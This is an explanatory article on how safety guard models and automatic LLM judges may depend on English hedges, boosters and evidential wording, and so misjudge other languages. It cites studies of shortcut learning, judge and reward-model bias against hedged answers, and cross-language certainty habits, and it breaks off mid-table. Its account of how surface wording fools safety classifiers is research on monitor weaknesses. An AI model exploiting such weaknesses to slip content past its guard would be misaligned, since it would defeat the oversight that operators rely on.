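# Why safety classifiers tuned on English certainty cues may fail across languages

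## How languages mark certainty and evidence, and how a classifier could come to depend on it

Every language has ways to show how sure speakers are of a claim and how they came to know it. English mostly uses optional words, such as "definitely", "perhaps" and "reportedly". Many other languages express much of this with verb endings or small particles, and in some of them the grammar requires speakers to choose one.

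Companies that run large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use automatic classifiers to decide which requests and answers are safe. Much of the training text for those classifiers is in English or machine-translated from English. If a classifier has learned to treat English words of certainty as a sign of danger, or of harmlessness, it might misjudge people who write in a language that marks certainty in the verb. Whether this happens is an open question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

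### Hedges, boosters and evidentials

A certainty cue is any word, ending or construction that signals how sure a speaker is. A hedge is a cue that weakens a claim ("Perhaps the bridge is closed", "I think the bridge is closed"), and a booster is one that strengthens it ("The bridge is definitely closed"). Papers on language models often call these "weakeners" and "strengtheners". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), an early study of how such wording affects language models, distinguishes strengtheners that assert a claim is true from those that take its truth for granted, such as "realised" in "She realised that the bridge was closed".

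Epistemic modality is the expression of how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true. For example, "The bridge might be closed" expresses less certainty than "The bridge must be closed by now." An evidential is a grammatical marker whose main purpose is to show how the speaker knows something, whether by seeing it, inferring it, or hearing it from others. Evidentials that mark information heard from others are called reportatives. English can express all of this with ordinary vocabulary, such as "I saw", "apparently", and "I heard that", but speakers can leave these words out.

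A speaker's source of information and her certainty can vary independently. She may doubt something she saw herself, yet be quite certain of train times she has only read. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, maintains that evidentials have no direct connection with truth or reliability, and that a speaker can lie by choosing the wrong one. She also acknowledges that evidentials carry overtones of doubt or certainty in some languages. Linguists disagree about how much, if at all, a reportative weakens a claim.

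*Evidentials* (Aikhenvald, 2015) gives an example from Nheengatú, a lingua franca of north-west Amazonia. Someone who watched a man called Aldevan leave says *u-sú u-piniatika*, "he went fishing". Aldevan's aunt, who did not see him go, tells a visitor *u-sú u-piniatika paá*. The particle *paá* shows that she heard it from somebody else. An English-speaking aunt would probably just say "He went fishing".

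Six meanings recur in the systems Aikhenvald surveys: seeing, other senses (mainly hearing), inference from visible traces, assumption from reasoning, report without a named source, and report with one. Systems commonly offer two to five choices, so one marker may cover several meanings. Leaving out a marker can also indicate the source. In Ersu, a Tibeto-Burman language, an unmarked verb means that the speaker perceived the event directly, whereas an unmarked English verb is compatible with any source.

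### How common are they?

In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, part of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database that maps grammatical features across samples of languages, de Haan found no grammatical evidentials in 181 of 418 languages. Another 166 have only indirect evidentials, which mark inference or hearsay. The remaining 71 have both indirect and direct evidentials. Direct evidentials mark that the speaker saw or otherwise sensed the event. Evidentials are almost absent from Africa and widespread in the Americas. Many European languages have only indirect ones.

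Where the marker sits in the sentence matters for any software that looks for it. de Haan, in *Coding of Evidentiality*, sorted the same 418 languages by form:

| Form of the marker | Languages |
|---|---|
| Verbal affix or clitic (a clitic is a short form that leans on a neighbouring word, like the "'ll" in "she'll") | 131 |
| Separate particle | 65 |
| Part of the tense system | 24 |
| Modal morpheme (such as a verb meaning "must") | 7 |
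| Mixed | 10 |
| No grammatical evidentials | 181 |

A particle like Nheengatú *paá* is a separate word, so a programmer could put it on a list. An affix is harder to isolate. An evidential that has fused with tense is the hardest, because a single verb ending marks both that the event is past and that the speaker witnessed it.

WALS records evidentials in 237 of 418 languages, or 57 percent, while Aikhenvald puts them in "more than a quarter" of the world's languages. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as an evidential. For Aikhenvald, a modal verb, a perfect tense or a verb like "seem" that picks up a sense of hearsay is only an "evidentiality strategy" until the source of information becomes its main meaning. De Haan's definition is broader, and WALS counts even Dutch. *Het moet een goede film zijn*, literally "it must be a good film", can mean that the film is good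 by all accounts, though the speaker has no direct evidence. De Haan includes *moeten* because in this use it doesn't express a judgement about likelihood, and excludes English "must" because it does. WALS also lists French as having evidentials, while Aikhenvald cites the French conditional, which speakers use for unconfirmed reports, as a standard example of an evidentiality strategy.

Dutch explains only part of the difference, since the WALS share would still be 55 percent without the seven languages that use modal morphemes. The rest of the gap presumably comes from affixes, particles and tense forms that the two linguists would classify differently, and from the choice of languages, since WALS uses a sample. Even by the lower figure, well over a thousand languages would have evidentials. But the number of languages is a poor guide to how many people a classifier might misjudge, and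 Turkish and Japanese matter more to a chatbot company than most of the others.

### Guard models and shortcuts

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a language model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such classifier, explains that an operator can use the label to allow a request, block it, log it or pass it to a human. The output is usually brief. Llama Guard 4 returns a safe-or-unsafe label and a category of harm. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, also labels whether an answer is a refusal, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic.

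Developers train a guard model by showing a neural network many labelled texts, comparing its output for each with the correct label, and slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. For *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the multilingual collection held about 1.64 million answers, 27.4 percent of them unsafe. Roughly 585,000 were in English, and the other 1.06 million came from PolyGuard's training set, which used machine translation to cover 17 languages. Translation from English is poorly suited to teaching evidentials. An English sentence often doesn't show how the writer knows something, so a translation system that must pick an evidential ending has to guess, and the guard model learns from those guesses.

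This procedure gives the network labels but not the reasons they are correct. Any feature that predicts the label will help reduce the error, even one that has nothing to do with safety. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label correct is called a shortcut.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for shortcuts in WildGuardMix, a widely used English training set. They scored each word $w$ against each label $y$ by local mutual information:

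$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm compares how often the label occurs in prompts containing the word with how often it occurs overall. If the word makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. The factor in front gives more weight to common words. In an invented example, half of all prompts are safe, and a word appears in a tenth of prompts, nine in ten of which are safe. Its score for the safe label is 0.09 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.05 with natural logarithms. A word ten times rarer, with the same share of safe prompts, would score a tenth as much.

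The five items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". This is because the safe prompts in the set were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands, a result of another language model writing many of them to a pattern. WildGuard, the guard model trained on this set, did well on a benchmark whose harmless prompts had similar wording, where 98 percent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. On a benchmark whose harmless prompts read more like commands, 40 percent were. Some of that drop may reflect a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects this measure even if the classifier behaves the same way, but the drop is consistent with WildGuard using wording as a shortcut.

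Answers have a similar problem. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited the same training set and found that 10,651 of its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Developers often get their safe answers from well-behaved models, which tend to refuse, and their harmful answers from models without safety training, which do not. Such data contains no refusals labeled harmful, so training on it does not teach a network to distinguish refusal from harmlessness.

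Ordinary accuracy tests may not expose this dependence. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) points out that if 80 percent of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a classifier could match the human labels either by recognizing safe answers or just by detecting apologies, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

Hedges could join the list if cautious chatbots write "may" and "in some cases" throughout their safe answers while the models that supply the harmful answers state things flatly. Hedges would then predict the safe label. This is a conjecture about the data, because Feng and colleagues counted refusals, and none of the top five items on Tasawong and colleagues' list is a hedge or a booster.

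### A toy score

A toy classifier shows what could go wrong. It adds one point for each English booster in a sentence and subtracts one for each hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score. It matches whole words against a list of boosters ("clearly", "definitely", "certainly") and a list of hedges ("perhaps", "might", "probably"), and ignores a match when a negation comes just before it. The study uses these lists to describe how models word their moral judgements, not to decide what is safe. The toy classifier adds "reportedly" to the hedges.

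The last sentence below is in Lezgian, a language of the eastern Caucasus, and uses de Haan's transcription. *Qe* means "today" and *sobranie* means "meeting". The verb *že-da-lda* consists of "be", a future marker and the reportative ending *-lda*. The full sentence means "They say that there will be a meeting today".

| Sentence | Cue on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| There will be a meeting today. | none | 0 |
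| There will definitely be a meeting today. | "definitely" | +1 |
| Reportedly, there will be a meeting today. | "reportedly" | −1 |
| *Qe sobranie že-da-lda.* | none | 0 |

The Lezgian sentence means nearly the same as the third English one but gets the same score as the first. A Lezgian speaker who marks a rumour as a rumour is therefore scored like someone stating it as fact. Suppose a filter for false rumours flags any sentence that scores zero or more, on the theory that people who hedge are not spreading the claim as fact. It would pass the English rumour and flag the Lezgian one. If the threshold were +1, so that the filter caught only emphatic claims, it would flag nothing in Lezgian.

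Both errors occur because every Lezgian sentence scores zero. The score can't distinguish one Lezgian sentence from another, so the threshold alone determines whether the filter silences Lezgian speakers or leaves them unprotected. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes this pattern more generally. When a moderation system is controlled by a single setting for each language, it will tend to miss a lot of harm in languages where it raises few false alarms, and to raise many false alarms in languages where it misses little harm.

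Adding *-lda* to the list is a poor fix because a search for those three letters would also match any unrelated word that ends in them. Someone would also still have to decide whether a reportative should count as a minus point, which linguists dispute.

The difference between making a claim and reporting one matters beyond the toy example. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examined classifiers for hate speech and misinformation and found that they often flagged people who were quoting a harmful statement to rebut it. The classifiers did worse on posts with quotation marks. Source marking is one way writers show that words are not their own, and these classifiers handled it badly even in English, where the marks are visible on the page.

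Real guard models are neural networks, which need not behave like word lists. A network splits text into fragments and builds a numerical representation of the whole passage. If it was trained on enough Lezgian alongside English translations, it may well represent *-lda* and "reportedly" in similar ways. It could then apply what it learned about hedged English to Lezgian, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Complicated verbs also don't seem to be a great obstacle in themselves. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which rich word-building predicts a model's performance only weakly once researchers control for how the text was split and how much of the language was in the training data. The toy score therefore shows a possible failure but doesn't prove that any deployed system fails this way.

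The comparison with a word list still has some basis. *The Illusion of Intent* tested linear probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to spot malicious prompts. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly until the researchers removed the telltale vocabulary. Their score then fell below 0.10, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so in most pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, they rated the harmless one as more likely to be harmful. Probes are much simpler than guard models, so this result suggests a risk for guard models but doesn't show that they fail in the same way.

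### What the claim needs

The claim that detectors tuned on English certainty cues will misjudge other languages is a chain, and it needs all three of these links:

1. The classifier uses certainty cues. Its verdict on an English text changes when only the hedges, boosters or source wording change.
2. The cues work differently in the other language, because they take another grammatical form or because speakers use them at other rates.
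3. That difference causes wrong verdicts, as opposed to some other disadvantage the language suffers.

No published study appears to test all three together. What exists is evidence on one link at a time, of uneven quality.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested automatic judges (language models that grade other models' answers) on hedged and boosted answers in English. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested judgments of safety. They gave eleven judge models pairs of answers that were identical except that one credited its content to an authoritative source, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. About half the judges were sensitive to the addition, and those judges marked the sourced version down, one of them by a net 48 points on a scale of 100. The direction is surprising because safe answers in the training data often cite sources. Source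 wording can evidently change a classifier's judgment even when it has no bearing on safety.

Language models also treat hearsay differently from plain information in tasks unrelated to safety. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a statement was, gave them one new piece of information, and asked again. The prompt introduced the information either as something "you learned" or with the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved the models' estimates 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. It also made some models more likely to move in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that English wording about a claim's source affects how models use the claim. A guard model built on such a model could be sensitive to that wording too, though Jhang did not test one.

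The link between languages is the best supported of the three. The typological counts establish the differences in grammar, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) documents differences in the use of certainty wording across five languages. Yet studies of certainty cues in language models often cover only English. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) acknowledges that the markers may mean different things in different languages and cultures, but studies only English. Researchers have tested models on evidential endings, as in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), but those tests did not involve safety classifiers.

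Verdicts clearly vary with language, but the evidence that certainty cues cause this is weak. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) took comparisons between answers, changed only the language, and found that four automatic judges reversed between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of their preferences. All four were most accurate in English. But the experiment covers only English, Chinese and mixtures of the two, concerns general quality rather than safety, and does not show what produced the reversals. Other possible causes include less training text, bad translations and poor splitting of words. HaloGuard 1.0's developers point to another. If the non-English examples in a training set are mostly disguised attacks, a guard model learns to treat the language or script itself as a sign of unsafe content, and will then be more likely to flag text in that language however its speakers mark certainty. *Why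 Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tries to separate such causes statistically, but does not include certainty cues among them.

Sabadin and colleagues come closest to connecting these steps. They ran five systems, from a plain keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on test cases in eleven languages that pair harmful messages with harmless ones of similar form. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Surface form therefore misleads guard models, more in some languages than in others. However, the study tested forms such as slurs and profanity and did not vary hedges or evidentials.

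An experiment could test the whole chain using the design of *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of automatic judges for Korean customer-support dialogues. The study changes only the sentence structure of a grading rule, keeps its meaning fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. A version for certainty cues would take harmless and harmful texts in a language with evidential endings, swap one ending for another, and record how often a guard model's verdict changed. It would then do the same with "reportedly" in English. Native speakers would also have to judge each pair, since a change of ending can change what the writer is committed to, and some changes of verdict would be correct.

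## English: automatic judges that mark down hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the most direct test of whether automatic evaluators respond to certainty wording. The benchmark adds a hedge or a booster to answers already known to be right or wrong and records whether a judge model's verdict changes. The verdict should stay the same, because the added wording doesn't change the facts in the answer.

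### How EMBER works

In one part of the benchmark, the judge is given a trivia question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. The 2,000 candidates came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and people had already marked each one right or wrong. In the other part, the judge is given an instruction and two responses, and has to pick the correct one without a reference answer. It judges each of the 823 pairs in both orders, because judge models often favour whichever response comes first or last.

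The researchers took the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models produce most often and had GPT-4o work them into the answers. Human annotators then checked that the changes hadn't affected whether the answers were correct, and that the wording sounded natural. Some of the wording is still clumsy, as in the correct answer "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

The study tested five judges: Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results below describe older judges. The table gives the percentage of cases each judge got right. The trivia columns cover GPT-4's 844 correct answers. In the pair columns, only the correct response contains a hedge or booster.

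| Judge | Trivia: plain | Trivia: boosted | Trivia: hedged | Pairs: plain | Pairs: boosted | Pairs: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 |

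The smaller Llama model rejected more than half of the correct trivia answers when they contained a hedge. Hedging in GPT-4's wrong answers raised the Llama model's accuracy on them from 46.8 to 87.2 percent. This gain reflected the same bias rather than skill, because the model tended to reject hedged answers whether they were right or wrong.

The boosted answers serve as a rough control because they show the effect of inserting extra words of any kind. For GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia, boosters caused a drop of 4.7 points and hedges a drop of 5.2, so the drop from hedges may have little to do with certainty. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the drop from hedges was at least about ten times the drop from boosters, which clumsy insertion can't easily explain. GPT-4-turbo showed a slight difference in the opposite direction on these answers. When judging pairs of responses, all five judges did best when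 the correct response was plain, worse when it was boosted and worst when it was hedged.

The penalty is large enough to change which model wins a comparison. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model's responses beat a weaker one's 58.6 percent of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses, they won only 22.8 percent of the time. A model trained to admit doubt could fall in the rankings for that reason alone.

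### Model size and human judges

EMBER's developers conclude that judges become more robust as they become more capable. The two Llama models support this: the smaller one lost 47.2 points on hedged trivia answers and the larger one only 3.0, while on pairs they lost 30.2 and 16.5 points. The OpenAI models fit less well, because GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on hedged trivia answers while the older GPT-4-turbo gained 2.0. GPT-4o also did much better on pairs than on trivia, so a judge that is robust in one task may not be in another. Changing the judge's instructions helped somewhat but did not remove the problem. If size matters, this is relevant to guard models too, because an operator who runs a classifier on every message has a reason to choose a small one.

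The wording hardly affected human judges' accuracy. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 trivia answers against the reference answers. They were right 87.3 percent of the time on both plain and boosted answers, and 87.0 percent on hedged ones. A sample this small could miss an effect of two or three points, but it would probably have revealed one as large as GPT-4o's. However, the annotators agreed with each other slightly less about hedged answers than about plain ones.

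### Why hedges cost more than boosters

The EMBER experiments don't test why hedges are penalised more. One possible reason is that hedges predict errors. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express certainty or explain their reasoning. Answers with boosters were right 53 percent of the time, and answers with hedges 32 percent. There is therefore some justification for favouring the response without a hedge when a judge can't determine the correct answer.

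This could explain part of the penalty when judges compare pairs of answers, but it is a weak justification on trivia questions, where the judge has the reference answer and doesn't need the hedge as a clue. Relying on the hedge there fits the definition of a shortcut. Some of EMBER's hedges are also close to refusals, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge might treat these as failures to answer, although the human annotators evidently did not.

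Another possible source is the human feedback used to train chatbots, the models usually used as judges. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model, a network that scores answers, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets of this kind. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95 versus 2.72 percent). In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text 9 percent more often than boosted text, and hedged text 8 percent less often than boosted text. They were therefore biased against hedges but did not favour boosters over plain text.

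But plain text already sounds confident. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening words of a chatbot's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time. The annotators preferred answers that implied confidence without stating it. That preference may not carry over easily to a language whose grammar requires speakers to mark the source of their information, because such a language may have no equivalent of the plain English sentence.

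A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Most of EMBER's judges ranked them in the same order, which makes human feedback a plausible origin of the bias. Confirming this would require retraining a judge on feedback without the bias and running EMBER again. EMBER's annotators did not show this dislike of hedges, but they were checking facts against a reference answer, while feedback annotators choose the answer they think is better.

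### Newer reward models

Reward models newer than the 2024 ones also mark down hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader of a public ranking. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version is less misleading.

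Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A network represents each text as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, $\mathbf{p}$, that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each text's representation that lay along it:

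$$\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The models penalised hedges much less after this change. They still scored the direct answer higher when they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but now scored the hedged answer higher when they could not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark, which includes safety questions, stayed at 70.1 percent. The penalty therefore seems to depend largely on a simple feature that developers can remove without harming the models' other judgements. The same method could show whether a Turkish or Japanese evidential ending activates the English hedging direction, but Fein and colleagues built their direction from an English phrase.

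Numerical certainty seems to affect scores differently from verbal certainty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews an experiment by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored the same answer higher when a higher confidence figure followed it. But Zhou and colleagues had found that verbal boosters lowered scores. The paper also cites evidence that human raters notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, which would further bias their feedback towards confidence.

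### Detectors built to find certainty

Nobody designed these judges to react to hedges. Other software exists to do just that, and its design shows how closely a detector can be tied to English. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, describe a competition in which 23 teams built programs to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. For the biology papers, the organisers' annotators marked four main kinds of cue:

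- auxiliaries, such as "may" and "could"
- verbs, such as "suggest" and "seem"
- adjectives and adverbs, such as "likely"
- conjunctions, such as "either ... or"

They also marked whole phrases such as "raises the question of", whose individual words express no doubt. A sentence with at least one cue counted as uncertain.

For Wikipedia, the annotators marked "weasel words", the site's name for wording that sounds informative but is vague or unsupported. These include "allegedly", "some people claim" and even "clearly", which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* lists as a booster. A cue can therefore indicate different things depending on the purpose of the labels, even within English. The best program scored 86.4 out of 100 on biology but only 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the cues are more varied. The score combines the share of flagged sentences that were uncertain with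 the share of uncertain sentences the program found.

Two years later, Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012) sorted cues by meaning in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*. Their detector separates statements that may or may not be true ("It may be raining"), beliefs, questions under investigation, and conditions. They assumed these types exist in every language, but they took their examples from English. They also warned translators that one language may express uncertainty with an auxiliary where another uses only a morpheme, a meaningful part of a word.

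Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a scale from one to six. Annotators at an American university used it to rate scientific findings by how certain they sounded. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated with its rating at only 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. One reason is that a sentence can express doubt without any listed hedge, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". A neural network trained on the ratings reached a correlation of 0.63 by using the whole sentence, but it had still learned what sounds certain to readers of English. Researchers have since built certainty classifiers for several languages.

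Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, put a hedging detector inside an automatic evaluator. The evaluator chooses between two explanations that a language model has written for rival answers to a question about cause and effect, and it counts hedging against an explanation. Used alone, the hedging score picked the right answer 56 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The developers chose openly to rely on hedging and could measure how much it contributed. Anyone moving the evaluator to another language would need to check that its certainty score still works there. A developer using an ordinary judge model might not know whether it relies on hedging too, and so might not think to check.

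### From judges to guard models

The evidence on judges comes almost entirely from English. The EMBER paper leaves other languages to future work, and Zhou and colleagues studied only English wording and U.S. participants.

A guard model also has a different task from a judge of answer quality. A hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the answer is dangerous, since harmful instructions can be just as harmful with "I think" in front of them. A guard model would learn to rely on hedges only if they were associated with one label in its training data, as refusal wording was with "unharmful" in the data that Feng and colleagues audited in August 2026. Their tests showed that guard models had learned that association. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not vary hedges or boosters in their tests of safety judges. EMBER shows that an automatic evaluator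 can depend on certainty wording when it shouldn't, but it doesn't show how many guard models do.

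## Five languages: the same certainty scale with different habits

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied hedges and boosters in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Speakers of all five can express anything from "it might be" to "it's definitely", but they use some parts of that range more than others. The study reviews earlier linguistic research, which found that English and French speakers mostly choose moderate wording such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers hedge by default, and German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters.

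The study examined whether language models have picked up these habits and how much people trust the resulting answers. It covered how sure an answer sounds, but did not look separately at the Japanese verb endings that mark a source of information.

### How the study measured certainty

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Part of it already existed in Japanese, as a machine translation that people had checked. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the English version of that part into French, German and Mandarin, which gave them 7,494 questions in all five languages.

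Language models' answers rarely indicate certainty or uncertainty unless the prompt calls for it, so each prompt began with ten sample answers, five that sounded certain and five uncertain. Ten crowdworkers per language supplied the wording. The researchers ran every question with three sets of samples on GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024.

Three annotators per language then rated the wording of GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak certainty, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong, with disagreements settled by majority. The figures below count only weak wording as hedges and only strong wording as boosters, so they exclude moderate phrases such as "It is likely" from both groups.

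To check how well the annotators agreed, the researchers used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two annotators chose the same label, and $P_e$ is how often they would have done so by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the study, English had the highest kappa at 0.45, followed by French at 0.44, German at 0.38, Japanese at 0.37 and Mandarin at 0.26. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that annotators agreed on 72.5 percent of the expressions, and 0.26 would mean that they agreed on 63 percent.

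The researchers suspect that agreement was low for Mandarin because its answers contained very few hedges, which were the easiest expressions to agree on. Most disagreements were about whether wording was moderate or strong. That boundary determines what counts as a booster, so the Mandarin booster rate is less certain than the others.

### Why each language had its own classifiers

Human labels for all three models would have cost too much, so the researchers trained classifiers to label the Llama answers. Each classifier learned to imitate one annotator, so each language needed its own set of three. The majority vote of each set matched the human label on 78.13 percent of examples held back from training, while individual annotators matched it 84.14 percent of the time.

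The human labels also show why a classifier trained only on English might have struggled. German annotators rated *Wahrscheinlich ist es X* ("It's probably X") as weak, while French annotators rated *C'est probablement X* as moderate, as English annotators did "It is likely X". Japanese annotators rated *X da to omou* ("I think it's X") as weak, while French and German annotators rated their equivalents, *Je pense que c'est X* and *Ich denke, dass es X ist*, as moderate.

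The annotators placed these phrases at different levels of certainty, even though a dictionary would pair them. Each language had only three annotators, so some of the differences may be between people rather than languages. Still, such differences could cause errors in tools like the one in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which converts hedging phrases into confidence scores. If developers fitted such a tool to English ratings and applied it to translated German, it could score *wahrscheinlich* as more confident than German readers find it.

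### How often each language hedges or boosts

Hedges made up 59 percent of the certainty cues in GPT-4o's Japanese answers, but only 4 percent in English and 9 percent in French. Boosters made up 42 percent of the cues in English, 53 percent in German and 80 percent in Mandarin. Every prompt contained equal numbers of certain and uncertain samples, so copying their proportions would have produced much smaller differences between languages. GPT-4o had apparently learned different habits for different languages, and they broadly matched those that linguists had described.

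Rathi and colleagues also worry that English habits could spread into other languages through cross-lingual transfer. Their results suggest this had not erased local differences in GPT-4o, at least in languages with plenty of training text.

The evidence on Chinese from studies of human writing is more mixed. *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles* (2011) compared 649 abstracts from eight journals and found markedly more hedges in English-medium journals than in Chinese-medium ones. But *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging* compared Chinese and Anglophone scholars who were all writing in English, and found a significant difference in frequency for only one type of hedge, "I" or "we" followed by a verb such as "think". The language and its publishing conventions may therefore matter more than the writer's background.

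The type of text matters too. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in the output of rinna, a family of small Japanese models trained on Wikipedia. No model used them in more than 0.7 percent of samples, even when the prompts concerned impossible events. Hedges are also rare in Wikipedia itself. A hedge detector could therefore need different settings for an encyclopedia and a chatbot in the same language.

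### A detector that flags boosters

Suppose a company sends every boosted answer to a human reviewer, because it thinks confident errors do the most harm. This detector is purely illustrative, and Rathi and colleagues did not test any kind of safety filter. Applying GPT-4o's rates to 1,000 answers in each language, all containing a certainty cue, gives these results:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
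| Flagged answers | 420 | 800 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 46 | 144 |
| Flagged answers that are right | 374 | 656 |
| Flagged answers per error found | 9.1 | 5.6 |

The error counts use the study's finding that boosted answers were wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. The Mandarin reviewers have nearly twice as much to read, but they also find more errors per answer, so the detector isn't simply worse in Mandarin.

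If the company plans its staffing around English, it might have enough reviewers to read 420 answers per 1,000 and set the detector's threshold to send them exactly that many. The same threshold would send them 800 per 1,000 in Mandarin. If they read 420 of those at random, they would find about 76 of the 144 errors and miss the other 68. A stricter threshold for Mandarin would reduce the workload, but someone would need Mandarin data to set it and to check which errors it lets through. An alarm that goes off whenever more than half of recent answers sound certain would also go off constantly in Mandarin, though never in English.

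A system that reacts to hedges would have the same problem with Japanese. If a judge model applied its English bias against hedges to Japanese answers, it could mark down about 590 of every 1,000 answers containing a certainty cue, compared with about 40 in English.

These calculations leave out the answers without any certainty cue. GPT-4o often ignored the instruction to include one, and the study dropped those answers from its results. Adding them back changes the comparison:

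| Language | Answers with a cue (%) | Boosters among the cues (%) | Boosted answers per 1,000 of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.2 | 42 | 123 |
| German | 54.8 | 53 | 290 |
| Mandarin | 23.4 | 80 | 187 |

German now creates the most work of the three, and Mandarin creates about 1.5 times as much as English instead of 1.9 times. A company would therefore need to know how often its chatbot uses any certainty cue, and which ones. Neither table describes ordinary chatbot use, because the prompts asked for the cues.

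### Why boosted answers were wrong more often outside English

The error rate for boosted answers rises from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. Most of that rise probably reflects GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Mandarin, rather than boosters being a less reliable sign of a correct answer. The table compares the error rate for all answers, calculated from the study's accuracy figures, with the error rate for boosted answers.

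| Language | GPT-4o: all | GPT-4o: boosted | Llama 70B: all | Llama 70B: boosted | Llama 8B: all | Llama 8B: boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0 | 11.3 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 38.0 |
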